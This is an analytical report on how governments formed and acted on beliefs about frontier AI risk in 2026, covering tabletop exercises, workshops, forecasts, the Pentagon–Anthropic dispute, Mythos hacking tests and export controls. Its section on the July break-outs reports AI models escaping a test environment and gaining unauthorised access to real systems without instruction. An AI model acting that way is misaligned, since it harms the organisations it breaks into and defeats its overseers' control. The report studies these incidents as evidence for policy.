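RAND's European exercises come closest to showing how serving officials react. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

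Criminals in the scenario were using a frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so any influence the ministers had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use.

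The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because they had no agreed threshold for a crisis. This delay looks avoidable. A government could decide in advance that, for example, attacks on a certain number of hospitals within 48 hours would trigger a meeting of ministers, whatever the ministers thought of AI.

The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, and relied on voluntary and possibly biased assessments from its developer. A government that has put public money into a company has a motive to accept a reassuring answer. The officials wanted independent technical capacity, and suggested using public funding and contracts to obtain more information from developers.

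Here too, the scenario helped produce the request for independent testing. An exercise about an untrustworthy developer will make such testing look valuable, and one of the organisations behind the exercise does this testing professionally. The recommendation may still be right, since American practitioners made the same complaint without taking part in an exercise.

### Thirty people in Ottawa

Workshops without role-play are less demanding for participants but let them question the premises. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard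 but not reveal who said it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how they built the scenarios. They combined five possible paths for AI capabilities up to 2030, from a stall to exponential growth, with two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. This gave 30 combinations, from which they selected five:

- AI stalls, and the main danger is that people misuse existing systems.
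- AI keeps improving without reaching AGI, and society comes to depend on it too heavily.
- Two or more actors each control an ASI, and may go to war.
- One actor controls the only ASI, and may become a tyrant.
- Nobody controls the ASI.

Participants considered what each scenario would mean for national security and how governments might respond. The main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or ASI within five years.

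That finding partly reflects how the scenarios were chosen. Three of the five involve ASI by 2030, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme cases because these are harder and more neglected. That's a reasonable way to plan a workshop, but it means the time participants spent on ASI doesn't show how likely they thought it was. According to its preface, the final report doesn't necessarily reflect all participants' views, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the opinion of Canadian intelligence.

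Cass-Beggs and da Mota make a case for planning that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. They write that even if AGI or ASI had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plan. A sceptic could accept that and still reject much of what they recommend. A 5% chance easily justifies writing a plan, which costs a few salaries. But they also recommend preventing any actor in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. That needs a much longer argument, because it would require the agreement of the United States and China and might delay great benefits.

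Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge continuing disagreement about which path is most likely. They think humans are highly unlikely to control an artificial superintelligence, at least if it arrives soon, but they included two scenarios in which it is controllable because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that.

### Eighty people at the Capitol

Six months later, on 18 September 2025, about 80 people from government, security institutions, universities, industry and civil society met at the US Capitol, also under the Chatham House Rule. They included two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The Federation of American Scientists organised the forum with the Future of Life Institute, which funded both the forum and the 2026 practitioner survey.

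The organisers asked how policymakers should understand advanced AI, what warning signs might precede a shift to more general and autonomous systems, and which steps the government could take that would be worthwhile whatever happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records broad agreement that such systems could threaten national security even if nobody knows when they will arrive. Participants thought common benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic danger, and wanted more planning, wargames and technical expertise inside government. Speakers were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI", because private companies in many countries do most of the research and no government could take control of it in secret.

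The speakers did not agree on what AGI is. One described it as the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by computing power. Another stressed "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war, and a third wanted to reserve the term for systems that speed up AI research itself. An official preparing for the first would worry about economic and military power, for the second about intelligence work, and for the third about having little time to prepare. Estimates of when AGI would arrive also varied widely.

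China was the other unresolved subject. Panellists cautioned against assuming that the United States and China were racing for AGI, since Beijing's "AI Plus" strategy emphasises spreading AI through existing industries. Several thought that competition between companies drove the pace of AI development more than either government did. But participants saw signs that China's leaders were paying more attention to advanced AI, and had too little information to say what this meant.

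No-regrets steps appeal to a divided group because its members can support them for different reasons, but these steps usually involve trade-offs that some would regret. For example, one option in the federation's report is a coordination hub for AI risk, modelled in part on the National Counterterrorism Center. The hub would need scarce specialists whom the armed forces also want for this year's systems, and an official who considers AGI a distraction would regret assigning them to it. The federation says that listing an option doesn't imply that any participant endorsed it.

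### Eleven forecasts that barely moved

Unlike these meetings, a three-hour online workshop measured whether discussion changed anyone's mind. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports forecasts from 11 people on whether a US government project would build and acquire the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. A project would count only if the government decided when development started and stopped and obtained the finished model.

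The organisers listed 82 people and invited 26, of whom 11 came. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. The experts were closer to advisers than to ministers, and their past employers included the defence department, the CIA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, an Energy Department laboratory and the government divisions of two AI companies.

Participants first trained in expressing uncertainty, then made private forecasts and wrote down their reasons. Next they saw one another's forecasts, followed by data on 35 earlier American technologies. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects in the data but 23% of the past AI developments. After a discussion, participants gave their final answers.

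The final forecasts averaged 34% overall, 40% among the experts and 28% among the forecasters. Individual forecasts still differed widely. In a linear fit, the initial forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in the final ones (R² = 0.9).

R squared doesn't measure how far people moved, so that number is easy to misread. If five people forecast 5%, 15%, 30%, 45% and 75%, and each then moved exactly halfway to the average of 34%, their new forecasts would be 19.5%, 24.5%, 32%, 39.5% and 54.5%. The gap between the highest and lowest would halve from 70 points to 35, but R squared would be a perfect 1, because the new forecasts would still lie on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. The workshop's findings that updates were fairly small on average and that views hardly converged are better evidence that little changed.

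Stubbornness seems to be at most part of the explanation. All 11 people revised something, and eight raised their main forecast because of the historical data. The two who ended with the lowest forecasts also became less certain. One of them widened their range for what an ideal forecaster would say from 2–16% to 0–35%, which people who refuse to listen don't usually do. Initial answers predicted final ones less well on a question about whether the military or intelligence agencies would control a government project, mainly because several people had misunderstood the question at first and later corrected themselves.

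The participants may already have had well-formed views, since they all had experience with AI development or acquisition and had read the questions beforehand. But their average 90% range ran from 11% to 61%, so they were expressing a lot of uncertainty. Their estimates also mostly stayed apart after they saw that they disagreed, whereas well-informed people who respect each other's judgement should move closer together unless each thinks the others have overlooked something.

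The most likely explanation is that they learned little. The arguments they exchanged, about competition with China, tight budgets and the government's lack of AI talent, would have been familiar to anyone who followed the subject, and nobody presented a secret budget or a leaked plan. The historical data were new to them but were weak evidence. If every category counted equally, the data implied a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a range from 21% to 88%. Someone who considered past AI developments the closest comparison had good reason to keep their forecast low. The participants were trained in expressing uncertainty before they made their first forecasts, so any effect of the training would not appear as a change between forecasts.

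This remains a judgement because it rests on 11 people and one afternoon, but a future workshop could test it. Before the discussion, the organisers could ask each participant what her estimate would be if Congress voted $100 billion for a government AI project, or if a leading company refused to work with the armed forces. If she would move 30 points on such news but hears nothing like it in the workshop, leaving her estimate unchanged does not make her stubborn. Saying beforehand that no news would move her does show stubbornness.

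## How Claude Mythos changed official views and decisions in 2026

The forecasters in that workshop heard little that should have changed their minds. In 2026, US officials heard much more, mostly about one company's models, and had to make decisions while the news was still coming in. Comparing the dates of the evidence with the dates of the decisions rules out some explanations for what the officials did.

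### The Pentagon breaks with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company did not allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

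Amodei refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to the surveillance on moral grounds and to the weapons mainly on practical ones, writing that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He cited no error rates, but said the department had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability.

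Hours before Amodei's refusal, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said, as quoted by Zeale, that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He still wanted Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. So the two sides were arguing mostly about who sets the limits, and a trial of Claude in a weapon would not have settled that.

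Fortune (2026) reported that by 28 February President Trump had ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

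The Pentagon had threatened to call Anthropic a security risk, and also to use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to meet defence needs. Amodei had complained that these threats contradicted each other, because the second implied that Claude was essential. But a department can need a product and distrust its supplier, as many governments that rely on foreign gas do.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that she found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. She ruled that designation unlawful in August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she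 found the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The appeals court considered whether the department had enough grounds for its conclusion, while Lin also considered why officials had acted. The officials could have had reasonable grounds for their fear and still have acted out of annoyance.

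The Pentagon had made its main decisions a month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Officials may have heard about the model privately, but neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic based its public case on the model's hacking ability. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 9 March that the company's lawsuit would not change the decision (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal*, 2026).

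### Mythos reaches the agencies

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to more than 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American banks and power plants, was not among them, although other government agencies were using the model. Anthropic had briefed CISA, but the agency could not check the company's claims without access.

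eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and spies on foreign networks, was testing Mythos on flaws in Microsoft's software, although it belongs to the Defence Department. The article also describes a shift within the administration towards using Anthropic again, and reports that some parts of government had never stopped using Claude. *NSA using Claude Mythos for ‘offensive cyber operations,’ report claims* (NewMaxx, 5 June 2026) relayed a report that the NSA was attacking foreign targets with the model and had about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

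If these reports are right, one part of the Defence Department was adopting a product from a company that the department's leadership had labelled a risk. The removal order allowed up to 180 days, so old versions of Claude could lawfully stay in use during that time, but this does not explain why the NSA started using a new model.

Legislators saw less evidence. Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed-door live demonstration, which an aide told CyberScoop "reinforced the urgency" of getting such models to federal agencies, including civilian defenders. The word "reinforced" suggests that the aide already held this view. A demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability, because the audience does not see failed attempts.

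### What Senator Warner said

On 11 June the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing called *AI and the American Dream* (2026). The four listed witnesses came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now. None came from the NSA or Anthropic, so none was in a position to confirm or correct what came next.

Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, brought up Mythos while arguing that the government should not rely on companies to test their models voluntarily. He said "thank God it was Anthropic", then recalled what General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him. "This tool broke into almost all of our classified systems," Warner said, "not in weeks but in hours." He also warned against depending on "a less ethical CEO". The longer version of the remark comes from an anonymous newsletter,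 Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, and the sentence about classified systems also appears in the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

Warner's claim about the model's capabilities included almost none of the kinds of detail that the AI Security Institute later published about its Zero Energy test. He did not say how many systems the NSA tried, where the model started, whether anyone was defending the systems, or how much people helped the model. Classified networks normally have no connection to the public internet, so the testers probably had to give the model a way in or a copy of the network to work on.

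An unnamed US official described some of the test conditions to the Associated Press. Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the tests through Project Glasswing. Within hours the model had identified "certain vulnerabilities" in highly sensitive systems, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Finding a flaw is often only the start of a break-in. An attacker may need to combine several flaws, and some turn out to be useless. The official's account is therefore less dramatic than Warner's, although it does not rule his out. Mythos may have found the flaws in hours and broken in days later, alone or with human help, and either Rudd or Warner may have shortened the story.

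Other accounts give different details. Virtual Uncle says the NSA most likely used replicas of its networks, while Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* says the NSA used the model to probe its own classified networks. Neither provides a document as evidence. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* says the model got into nearly every classified system on which the testers tried it. Warner's claim was broader, covering "almost all of our classified systems". If the testers tried ten systems and the model got into nine, the IBTimes version would be right, but Warner's could be wildly wrong, since the government has far more than ten classified systems.

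The sentence became famous after The Economist quoted it, and people on social media misreported it as an NSA announcement of a breach, although the NSA had announced nothing. The article's author, Shashank Joshi, then wrote, "It would be a mistake to read that literally, I think." He expected that the result depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out caveats. His clarification is sensible, but it is a well-informed journalist's inference and adds no facts about the test. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* changed the setting of the remark to an Intelligence Committee hearing, which makes it sound more like a finding from an inquiry.

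Specialists mostly disputed the claim's implications. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), security advisers told organisations to divide up their networks, isolate what they cannot modernise and get better at detecting intruders. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Some of the signatories worked for companies that wanted access to the models. But if the signatories were right, restricting Mythos would protect less than officials hoped, and the classified networks would be in more danger, because rivals could use other tools.

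Warner does not seem to have repeated the claim in his main later statements on AI. He proposed mandatory testing in a Senate speech on 21 July, but the prepared text, which his office published in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), does not include the claim. He may have had doubts, or somebody may have reminded him that the subject was classified. The NSA's silence is no more informative, because an agency would decline to discuss weaknesses in its secret networks whether the story was true or false.

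A cautious official could reasonably believe that Mythos quickly found serious flaws in several classified systems, because Warner regularly receives classified briefings and the unnamed official supported that claim. But the cautious official would need to see the test report before believing that the model could get into such systems from outside, without help, while someone was monitoring them.

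### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

The White House abandoned a draft order on reviewing AI models in May. On 2 June Trump signed another, Executive Order 14409, which lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the companies agree. FedScoop reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Warner the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety" and denied that the administration had scaled it back. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the administration was failing to deal with AI's threats and asked for Bessent to testify.

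By then Mythos had been in the news for nearly two months and agencies had been using it for at least six weeks, but the White House was still not persuaded to make testing compulsory. Officials may have considered the model dangerous but expected the harm from slowing American companies to outweigh the benefits of compulsory reviews.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of its new Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models immediately, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone. According to Straight Arrow, the United States had never before applied export controls directly to an AI model.

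The department did not disclose its reason. Five Democratic senators, Warner among them, wrote in August that officials later described it as a "narrow jailbreak finding", meaning that somebody had found a way around the models' safeguards. Their letter, in Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), sets out what happened next. The department and Anthropic negotiated in private for eighteen days. On 26 June some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls, so that customers could use the models again on 1 July. (Ratcliffe compared frontier models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended.)

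Virtual Uncle argues that officials were worried less about the jailbreak than about the model's basic skill at hacking, which nobody can patch. It cites Warner's remark as evidence and says officials used the ban to force Anthropic to brief them before future releases. The dates give this theory little support. Mythos 5 was just as good at hacking on 30 June as on 12 June, so fear of its skill cannot by itself explain why the department relented. Either a fix for the jailbreak or a private promise from Anthropic to cooperate would explain it, but outsiders cannot tell which it was without a record of the negotiations.

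The fact that Warner spoke the day before the order also means little. Rudd, the administration's own general, had already told him about the test and could have told the administration at least as early. The public release of Fable 5 was more recent, and a way around its safeguards would have mattered much more once anybody could use the model.

The order covered only foreigners because Commerce was using export controls, which are about foreigners. Its scope is also weak evidence of what officials feared, since an American criminal with a jailbroken model is dangerous too.

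The withdrawal did harm that a narrow concern might not have justified. The order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few bodies that could test Mythos and publish the results. The controls were still in force when the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their warning about frontier models on 22 June. The senators pointed out that the share price of a Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the suspension, though this reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched. Anthropic said the government's concern did not warrant such steps.

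### One company, several policies

By midsummer the parts of the US government had taken very different positions on Anthropic's models:

| Body | Evidence it had | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Department leadership | Experience of using Claude on classified networks | Ordered the removal of Anthropic's products by September |
| NSA | Its own tests of Mythos | Kept using Mythos, reportedly for attacks as well |
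| CISA | A company briefing, but no access as of April | Could not test the model |
| White House | Briefings from Anthropic | Set up voluntary reviews |
| Commerce Department | A reported jailbreak | Forced a withdrawal, then reversed it |

These bodies could all have accepted that Mythos was excellent at finding software flaws, so their different responses do not imply five different beliefs about its capability. To the NSA, that ability made Mythos a good tool. To Commerce, it made a gap in the safeguards urgent, and to Hegseth, it was irrelevant if a supplier could veto what the armed forces did.

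The courts also caused some of the differences. MeriTalk reports that after conflicting rulings in the spring, Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude for any customer except the Pentagon. A civilian agency that kept its subscription was therefore doing what a judge allowed, and may have had no view on the model.

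In their August letter, the senators asked which officials decide whether a model is too dangerous, and named seven bodies that might be involved. They also asked how the administration distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. The second question matters more for learning from June, because the two problems call for different responses and the government had given the public no way to tell which one it had found.

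### The July break-outs as evidence

Until July, most of what officials knew about AI hacking came from tests in which people told a model to attack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company. Senators stressed that the models had done this "without any instructions to take those actions". On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

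These disclosures gave officials a new kind of evidence. Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for active loss of control: models must be capable of it, tend to act against people's wishes, and have enough access to do damage. A hacking test bears only on capability, while the OpenAI incident bears on all three. The Claude incidents are weaker evidence that models tend to act against people's wishes. Anthropic later explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, when a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company still judged that the models had disregarded signs that their targets were real.

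There is little evidence that the July disclosures changed any official's mind. Warner had argued against voluntary testing on 11 June, and he introduced his bill for mandatory testing on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, so he must have drafted it earlier. In August, he and his colleagues called the escape "a dramatic example", adding it to a case they had already made. The largest survey of US practitioners closed before the disclosures, so its responses can't show whether practitioners changed their views.

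The senators also used the incident to argue against excessive caution in what models may do, as well as for more testing of them. The company that OpenAI's models attacked had to investigate with a Chinese model, because the safeguards on American ones kept them from helping properly. Both arguments may be right, but people can easily take opposite lessons from one incident, which is a reason to ask what they thought before it.

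### The request to pause cryptography research

On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

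Both notices can be true. A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them in five years, so a weakness may threaten long-lived secrets well before anyone can use it to steal from bank accounts. An official who had read only one of the notices would have had a very different idea of how much time she had, depending on which one she read.

The announcement used "SI companies", short for Super Intelligence, as a name for an industry. The agencies were not reporting that anybody had built an artificial superintelligence.

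On 3 December the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story.

VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared,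 among other things, that China would steal the work.

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name any of the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

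They also did not mention a request to pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Citing it seems to be a polite refusal. But they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks. These steps partly meet what the NSA reportedly wanted.

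Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the agency was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause. The denial may not fully contradict those reports, because an agency that asked two companies to stop one line of work could honestly say that it was not slowing AI. The Times and VandeHei may also have relied on some of the same people.

The companies' claim is better supported than Warner's was. Two rivals reached similar findings separately, and the NSA's own specialists can check a mathematical weakness on paper. The companies are also acting as if they believe the claim. They had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards several years from now, but they now plan to do it in the first half of 2027, despite the expense and disruption. Their claim that they could break encryption with enough computing power is less certain, because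 it is a forecast and the power required might be more than anybody will have for a decade.

### What changed minds

Direct testing is the best explanation for the NSA's behaviour in the spring. The agency could try Mythos on software it understood, and it kept using the model even as its parent department was removing Anthropic's products. But the agency's leaders may have valued Claude all along. Nobody has published what they expected before the tests, so the public record can't show that testing changed their minds.

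Politics, in the broad sense of a contest over who is in charge, fits the dates and the public arguments around Hegseth's decision better than any belief about capability. Testing cannot explain the decision, because he and Amodei were not disagreeing about a test result. Lin's finding of retaliation supports the political explanation, but the appeals court's ruling is a reason not to treat it as complete.

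The June withdrawal looks most like a reaction to alarm. Commerce issued its order three days after a public release and began to undo it within two weeks. The company could comply only by shutting everything down, and officials who had planned the restriction for months would probably have considered how a company checks nationality. But hard bargaining could have looked much the same from outside, since a deliberately disruptive order is a good way to get a company to negotiate.

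Rivalry with China is the hardest explanation to test because nearly everyone cited it. Amodei did so when he refused the Pentagon, and more than 100 security experts cited America's adversaries when they asked Commerce to restore the models. In December, intelligence officials reportedly wanted cryptography research paused because China might steal it, while the companies argued that a pause would not stop adversaries. A worry shared by every side cannot explain why they chose differently, although they might all have acted more slowly without it.

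Public decisions also give an incomplete picture of what officials believed. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, officials who seemed relaxed about testing in their speeches may have been quite strict in private, and more worried than the voluntary order of June suggests.

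Knowing when the White House received the NSA's results on classified systems would help explain its decisions. If it already had them when it dropped the draft order in May, even striking evidence of danger did not make it want formal reviews at that point. If the results arrived between then and 2 June, they may be why Trump signed an order after all.

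## How beliefs about AI become decisions

A president cannot decide what to do about AI from a test result alone, even one as striking as the NSA reportedly had in the spring. He also has to compare the harm from a restriction that proves unnecessary with the harm from omitting one that was needed. Officials usually make this comparison in their heads, but writing it out takes only a few lines of algebra and sometimes shows that two people who disagree about the probabilities should still make the same decision.

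### The action threshold

Suppose a ministry must decide whether to buy emergency generators in case somebody uses AI to black out a city. If it buys them and no attack comes, it has wasted an amount C1. If it does not buy them and the attack comes, it ends up worse off by C2 than if it had bought them. Call the probability of the attack p. Compared with making the right decision, buying then costs (1 − p) × C1 on average, and not buying costs p × C2. The ministry should buy when

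p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of a danger above which acting costs less, on average, than not acting. If C1 is £10 million and C2 is £200 million, the threshold is 10/210, or about 5%. Three officials with different estimates of the danger would face these average costs:

| Probability of attack | Average cost of buying | Average cost of not buying |
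|---|---|---|
| 1% | £9.9 million | £2 million |
| 15% | £8.5 million | £30 million |
| 75% | £2.5 million | £150 million |

The officials who put the danger at 15% and 75% are far apart, but both should buy the generators. The official at 1% should not, so only the smaller disagreement, between 1% and 15%, is worth the staff's time.

The officials' disagreement would affect the decision if the measure were more expensive. If acting needlessly would cost £100 million, the threshold for acting rises to 33%, so the official who puts the probability at 75% should still act, but the one who puts it at 15% should not.

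An official can also work backwards from a threshold. A ministry that buys generators only when the risk of a blackout exceeds 25% is treating a blackout without them as three times as bad as a wasted purchase. She may not know how bad either outcome would be, but she can probably tell whether three to one seems right.

When the threshold for acting is low, officials need accurate estimates of small probabilities, which they are bad at giving. In Friedman's surveys, statements that officials gave a "remote" chance of being true were true 12% of the time, more than twice the 5% threshold in the example. An official who feels that an attack is too unlikely to justify cheap generators should therefore check that judgment before relying on it.

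### Where the threshold misleads

Officials seldom know the costs. If the ministry's estimates of the damage, C2, run from £20 million to £2 billion, the threshold for acting runs from 33% down to 0.5%, and the dispute is now about the damage instead of the probability. The cost of acting is also hard to foresee, as in June, when the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic cut off Britain's government testers. The measure may also fail. Generators that start only half the time prevent half as much damage, which raises the threshold from about 5% to nearly 10%.

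Irreversible harm is harder to handle. Averages suit a ministry that faces many small risks, because it can absorb a few losses, but a country cannot make up for a lost war by avoiding several others. An official might respond by treating such a loss as infinitely bad. The threshold for acting then falls to zero, and the formula justifies any measure against any danger, however far-fetched. People could use it to demand either a halt to AI development, for fear of rogue AI, or a crash programme, for fear of permanent Chinese domination.

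The formula also leaves out waiting for better evidence. Suppose the official at 15% can get a decisive test of the danger in a month, and can have generators immediately if she needs them. If an attack is coming this year, it is equally likely in any month. Waiting a month costs her, on average,

0.15 × 1/12 × £200 million = £2.5 million

while buying now costs £8.5 million, so she should wait. If the test took six months, waiting would cost £15 million, and she should buy now.

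The probability of an attack, p, may depend on what the ministry does, because a rival may react to a new weapon in a way it wouldn't react to generators. Suppose the ministry builds an AI weapon that would halve the damage from an attack, but the weapon frightens the rival into being twice as likely to attack. The expected damage is then the same as before, and the ministry has paid for the weapon. The weapon might instead deter the rival, and the ministry can't find out which will happen by testing it.

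### The Pentagon's bet on speed

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out the Department of War's AI strategy in a six-page memorandum to its leaders. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the match between what a system does and what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the word. It reads more naturally as referring to AI systems, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, which reports that the Navy's strategy repeats the trade-off, interprets it that way. But he was writing about adoption rates, so he could conceivably have meant agreement between offices.

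Hegseth gave no probabilities or costs, and he applied the same sentence to very different uses of AI. One of his seven lead projects, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it).

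Hegseth's argument depends on rivals exploiting American delay, and he expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future". American experts' estimates support him: they put China's models only about six months behind, so a year of extra testing could more than erase the lead. But the lead that matters in a war is in working military systems, and Chinese officers and engineers describe integration problems much like the American ones. Hegseth also writes that the United States already leads in integrating AI. A country that is ahead has more time for testing than one that is behind, although it may not stay ahead for long.

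He also has to be right that **speed** of adoption wins. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not found in law. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* makes a good case that delay does harm. AI can cut the time it takes to draft a contract from weeks to hours, and a department that is losing staff could end up with too few people for the old methods before it has the AI for new ones. Annett goes further in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* and expects faster decisions to be decisive in war.

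The main objection to fast adoption is that it can spread a bad tool. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by adoption rate instead of reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But deployments are easier to count than impact. According to The Decoder, GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million, about half the department's staff, in June 2026. These figures show that the Pentagon can distribute software quickly, but they don't measure whether anyone's plans improved.

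On **reliability**, Hegseth writes that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If so, a long review can make soldiers less safe, because they keep using an old model while a better one waits for approval. But a model that improves every day can still be too unreliable for a particular job, which was Amodei's objection to using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The July break-outs showed that newer, more capable models could also misbehave in new ways. Frequent updates also make a system harder to judge, because what a commander learns from checking fifty of its recommendations may not apply to the version she has a month later.

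Hegseth's argument works best where mistakes are reversible. He expects failures to speed up learning, and wants systems built from parts that the department can replace quickly. That is sensible for office software, because if a model drafts a bad contract, a lawyer can correct it and the department can quickly go back to the previous model. But nobody can take back a strike on the wrong building or a secret that an AI agent has sent to an outsider. Using one model everywhere also means that a single flaw may appear everywhere at once.

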